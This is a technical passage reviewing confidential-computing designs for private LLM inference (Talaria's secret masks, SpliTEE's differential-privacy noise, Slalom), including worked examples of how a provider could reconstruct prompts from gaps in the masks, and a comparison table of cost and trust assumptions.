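Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, present Talaria. The protected area performs every step that doesn't need the model's large weight matrices, such as normalisation, softmax and picking the next token. The graphics card multiplies by the weights. Before each multiplication, the protected area adds a secret mask *M* to the vectors *E*, and afterwards it subtracts the mask's effect:

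(*E* + *M*)*W* − *MW* = *EW*

To do this, the protected area needs *MW*, but the provider wants to keep the weights *W* secret from the client. Talaria therefore builds each mask *M* = *SB* from a public base *B* and fresh secret numbers *S*. The card computes *BW* once, in advance, and the protected area can then multiply *S* by *BW* to get *MW*.

For example, suppose *E* is (3, 4), the weights are 2 and 3, and the base is (1, 1). The right answer is 3 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 18, and the card has already returned 5 for *BW*. If the secret number is 7, the protected area sends (10, 11). The card returns 53, and the protected area subtracts 7 × 5 to get 18.

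Huang and colleagues attacked Talaria with the trained decoder of Luo and colleagues. Across four text collections, the decoder recovered an average of 97.56% of prompt tokens without protection and 1.34% with Talaria. For the answers, the figures were 97.51% and 1.25%. Confidential Prompting, which protects only the prompt, did not reduce how much of the answers the decoder recovered. Talaria's answers were identical to those of the unprotected model.

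Huang and colleagues tested Talaria on eight Nvidia H800 cards. With 256 input tokens, it needed 8.3 GB of protected memory per client for Qwen3 8B, about half as much as a full copy of the model. It also answered faster than a system that gives each client its own protected copy.

### What the mask leaves uncovered

In the small example, the operator of the card sees (10, 11) and knows that the mask is some multiple of (1, 1). Whatever the secret number is, the mask adds the same amount to both numbers, so their difference is still 1, as it was in (3, 4).

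The same happens in the real system. The base has fewer rows than the vectors have entries (half as many by default), because a full base would let the client calculate the weights. For Qwen3 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the mask therefore leaves 2,048 independent combinations of those entries unchanged. Far fewer are needed to identify one of about 150,000 tokens. The operator could compute the same combinations for every token in the vocabulary and look for the match, at least at the first layer, where each vector depends only on its own token.

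Huang and colleagues acknowledged the gap and tested it by giving the trained decoder only the uncovered part. It recovered 1.24% of tokens from a collection of image prompts. When the base was so small that 99% of the directions were uncovered, the decoder still recovered only 6.35%, compared with 96.87% from unmasked vectors. These last two results are hard to reconcile unless the attack adapted badly to the reduced vectors. The test is therefore weak evidence that the uncovered part is safe, and nobody has published an attack matched to it.

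The appendix's recommendation to use a separate base for each weight matrix may create a worse problem, because queries, keys and values come from three matrices applied to the same vectors. If the protected area also sends (6, 10), made from the base (1, 2) and the secret number 3, the operator learns that twice the first entry minus the second is 2. Together with the difference of 1, that gives (3, 4) exactly. In the real system, two differently masked copies would almost always be enough to calculate every entry.

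The formal proof of confidentiality assumes a mask that covers every direction, so it doesn't apply to the system as tested. The provider of an open model has no weights to hide, so it could use a full base.

### SpliTEE's removable noise

Batan Arachchige and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the protected area the weights. It can then draw noise *η* in every direction, compute *Wη* itself and subtract that from the card's result. Slalom, a 2019 design by Tramèr and Boneh, is similar but rounds everything to whole numbers and uses completely random masks. The masks hide the input completely, but the rounding changes the answers. SpliTEE keeps the model's usual number format and uses differential privacy to set the strength of its Gaussian noise.

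The server can tolerate much more noise here than in the earlier noise defences, because the protected area removes it before the next step. The noise causes only rounding errors. For example, a computer that keeps seven digits loses the fraction if it adds 1,000,000 to 0.123456 and then subtracts 1,000,000.

The paper's formula sets the standard deviation *σ* of each entry's noise to Δ/*ε*, where Δ bounds the distance between two inputs. After normalisation, Δ is at most 2√*d*‖*α*‖₄, where *d* is the width of the vector and *α* holds the layer's scaling factors. The table applies these formulas to Llama 3.2 3B, with a width of 3,072 and all scaling factors set to 1, which makes a typical entry about 1 in size. It also gives the chance that the noise makes a particular wrong token look closer than the right one, if their vectors are at right angles. The last column comes from the paper's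 test of 100 prompts with 200-token answers.

| *ε* | *σ* per entry | Chance that one wrong token looks closer | Answers identical to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 48% | 84% |
| 10 | 83 | 32% | 100% |
| 100 | 8 | 1 in a million | Not tested |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | Practically zero | Not tested |

When *ε* is 1, the operator can learn almost nothing from a single vector. Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a Llama model to reconstruct prompts from the masked vectors, with full knowledge of the noise. Its reconstructions had an F1 of 15.9%, lower than the 20.7% overlap between two unrelated prompts. Without noise, the F1 was 70.3%.

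However, the attack was weak. Without noise, the first vectors the card receives are normalised embeddings, which the provider could look up in its own table almost without error. The attack's trained model also failed with *ε* at 1,000, where a nearest-token search should succeed easily. Its failure with *ε* at 1 is therefore less reassuring than the small amount of information in each vector.

The operator also receives 84 vectors for each prompt token in Llama 3.2 3B, because each of the model's 28 layers sends three kinds of masked input to the card. Under the paper's rule for adding up privacy budgets, an *ε* of 1 per vector becomes √84, or about 9.2, for the whole set. In the worst case, an attacker deciding between two words would then be wrong about twice in a million tries. Real vectors are closer together than in the worst case, but an attacker who knows the weights could calculate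 what each candidate would produce in every layer and combine the evidence. Batan Arachchige and colleagues note that a full guarantee would have to count all these messages and would need an overwhelming amount of noise.

SpliTEE took 8.4 times as long as an unprotected card, compared with 14 times for running everything inside TDX. Part of the speed comes from preparing the noise masks and their corrections in advance. Each mask works only once, so the system must store more than 3 MB for every token, or about 1 GB for a 100-token prompt with a 200-token answer. The slow processor must also compute every correction, because giving that work to the card would reveal the noise. A server with constant traffic could run out of prepared masks.

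### What the hardware has to guarantee

All designs of this kind rely on the chip maker. If someone steals a signing key or the chip has a flaw, a fake protected area could pass the attestation check. Attestation also shows only which program is running, so the user still has to trust that someone has examined that program and found no way for it to leak the prompt.

Side-channel attacks can reveal information about data in protected areas without reading it directly, for example by observing how long an operation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Physical attacks tamper with the machine itself. Both 2026 designs exclude side channels from their guarantees, and Huang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks. That is a large exception when the suspected attacker is the provider, who can open the machine.

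Both designs also assume that the provider follows the protocol. Slalom can check whether the card's results are correct, but the other two don't, so a card that returned false results could change the answer unnoticed. Talaria also doesn't hide how long the prompt or the answer is.

The table compares the options. CipherGPT combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing.

| Approach | Whom or what the user must trust | Output | Cost in tests |
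|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The machines not to pool their rows | Same | 6 to 8 times as slow as unprotected BERT, with 8 row machines |
| Puma | The machines not to pool their shares | Approximated | About 270 to 380 times as slow as unprotected BERT |
| CipherGPT | The encryption and the protocol | Approximated | 25 minutes per token for GPT-2 |
| Whole model in TDX | The chip maker and the program inside | Same | 14 times as slow as a graphics card |
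| Talaria | The same, and a mask with gaps | Same | Half the protected memory of a full copy |
| SpliTEE, *ε* = 1 | The same, and noise that may not hold across layers | 84% of answers identical | 8.4 times as slow as a graphics card |

For a question like the one about Anna Berg, running the whole model in protected hardware avoids the weaknesses of both masks, because the operator receives no vectors to invert. Giving each user a separate copy of the model is expensive, but if many users share one copy, a single flaw in the program could expose all their prompts.
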